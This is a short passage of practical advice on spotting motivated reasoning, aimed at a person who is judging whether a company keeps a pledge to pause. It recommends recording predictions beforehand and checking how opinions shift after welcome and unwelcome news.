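She should write a separate prediction for each opinion she cares about, such as whether the leaders are sincere and whether their promises are reliable. Lilley and Wheaton found that people who had predicted their reaction showed less motivated reasoning on the exact question they had answered, but no less on a closely related one. A week later, the bias had partly returned even on the original question, so she should keep her notes and reread them when the news comes.

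Once the company has acted, and preferably before she reads any commentary, she can test whether her view of lone pauses explains her reaction. She imagines being certain that a lone pause would help and decides how the announcement would then affect her opinion of the company. She then does the same while imagining she is certain it wouldn't help. If she would think worse of the company in both cases, her view of lone pauses can't be why the news counts against it. She may have another good reason, such as a belief that companies that care mainly about profit almost always drop such pledges, but she should check whether she wrote that down beforehand or thought of it only after hearing the news.

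A difference of a few points from her prediction means little, and the company may do something she never considered, so her notes will be more useful after several announcements. If her opinion repeatedly changes as much as she predicted after welcome news but hardly at all after unwelcome news, she should suspect that she is protecting that opinion.
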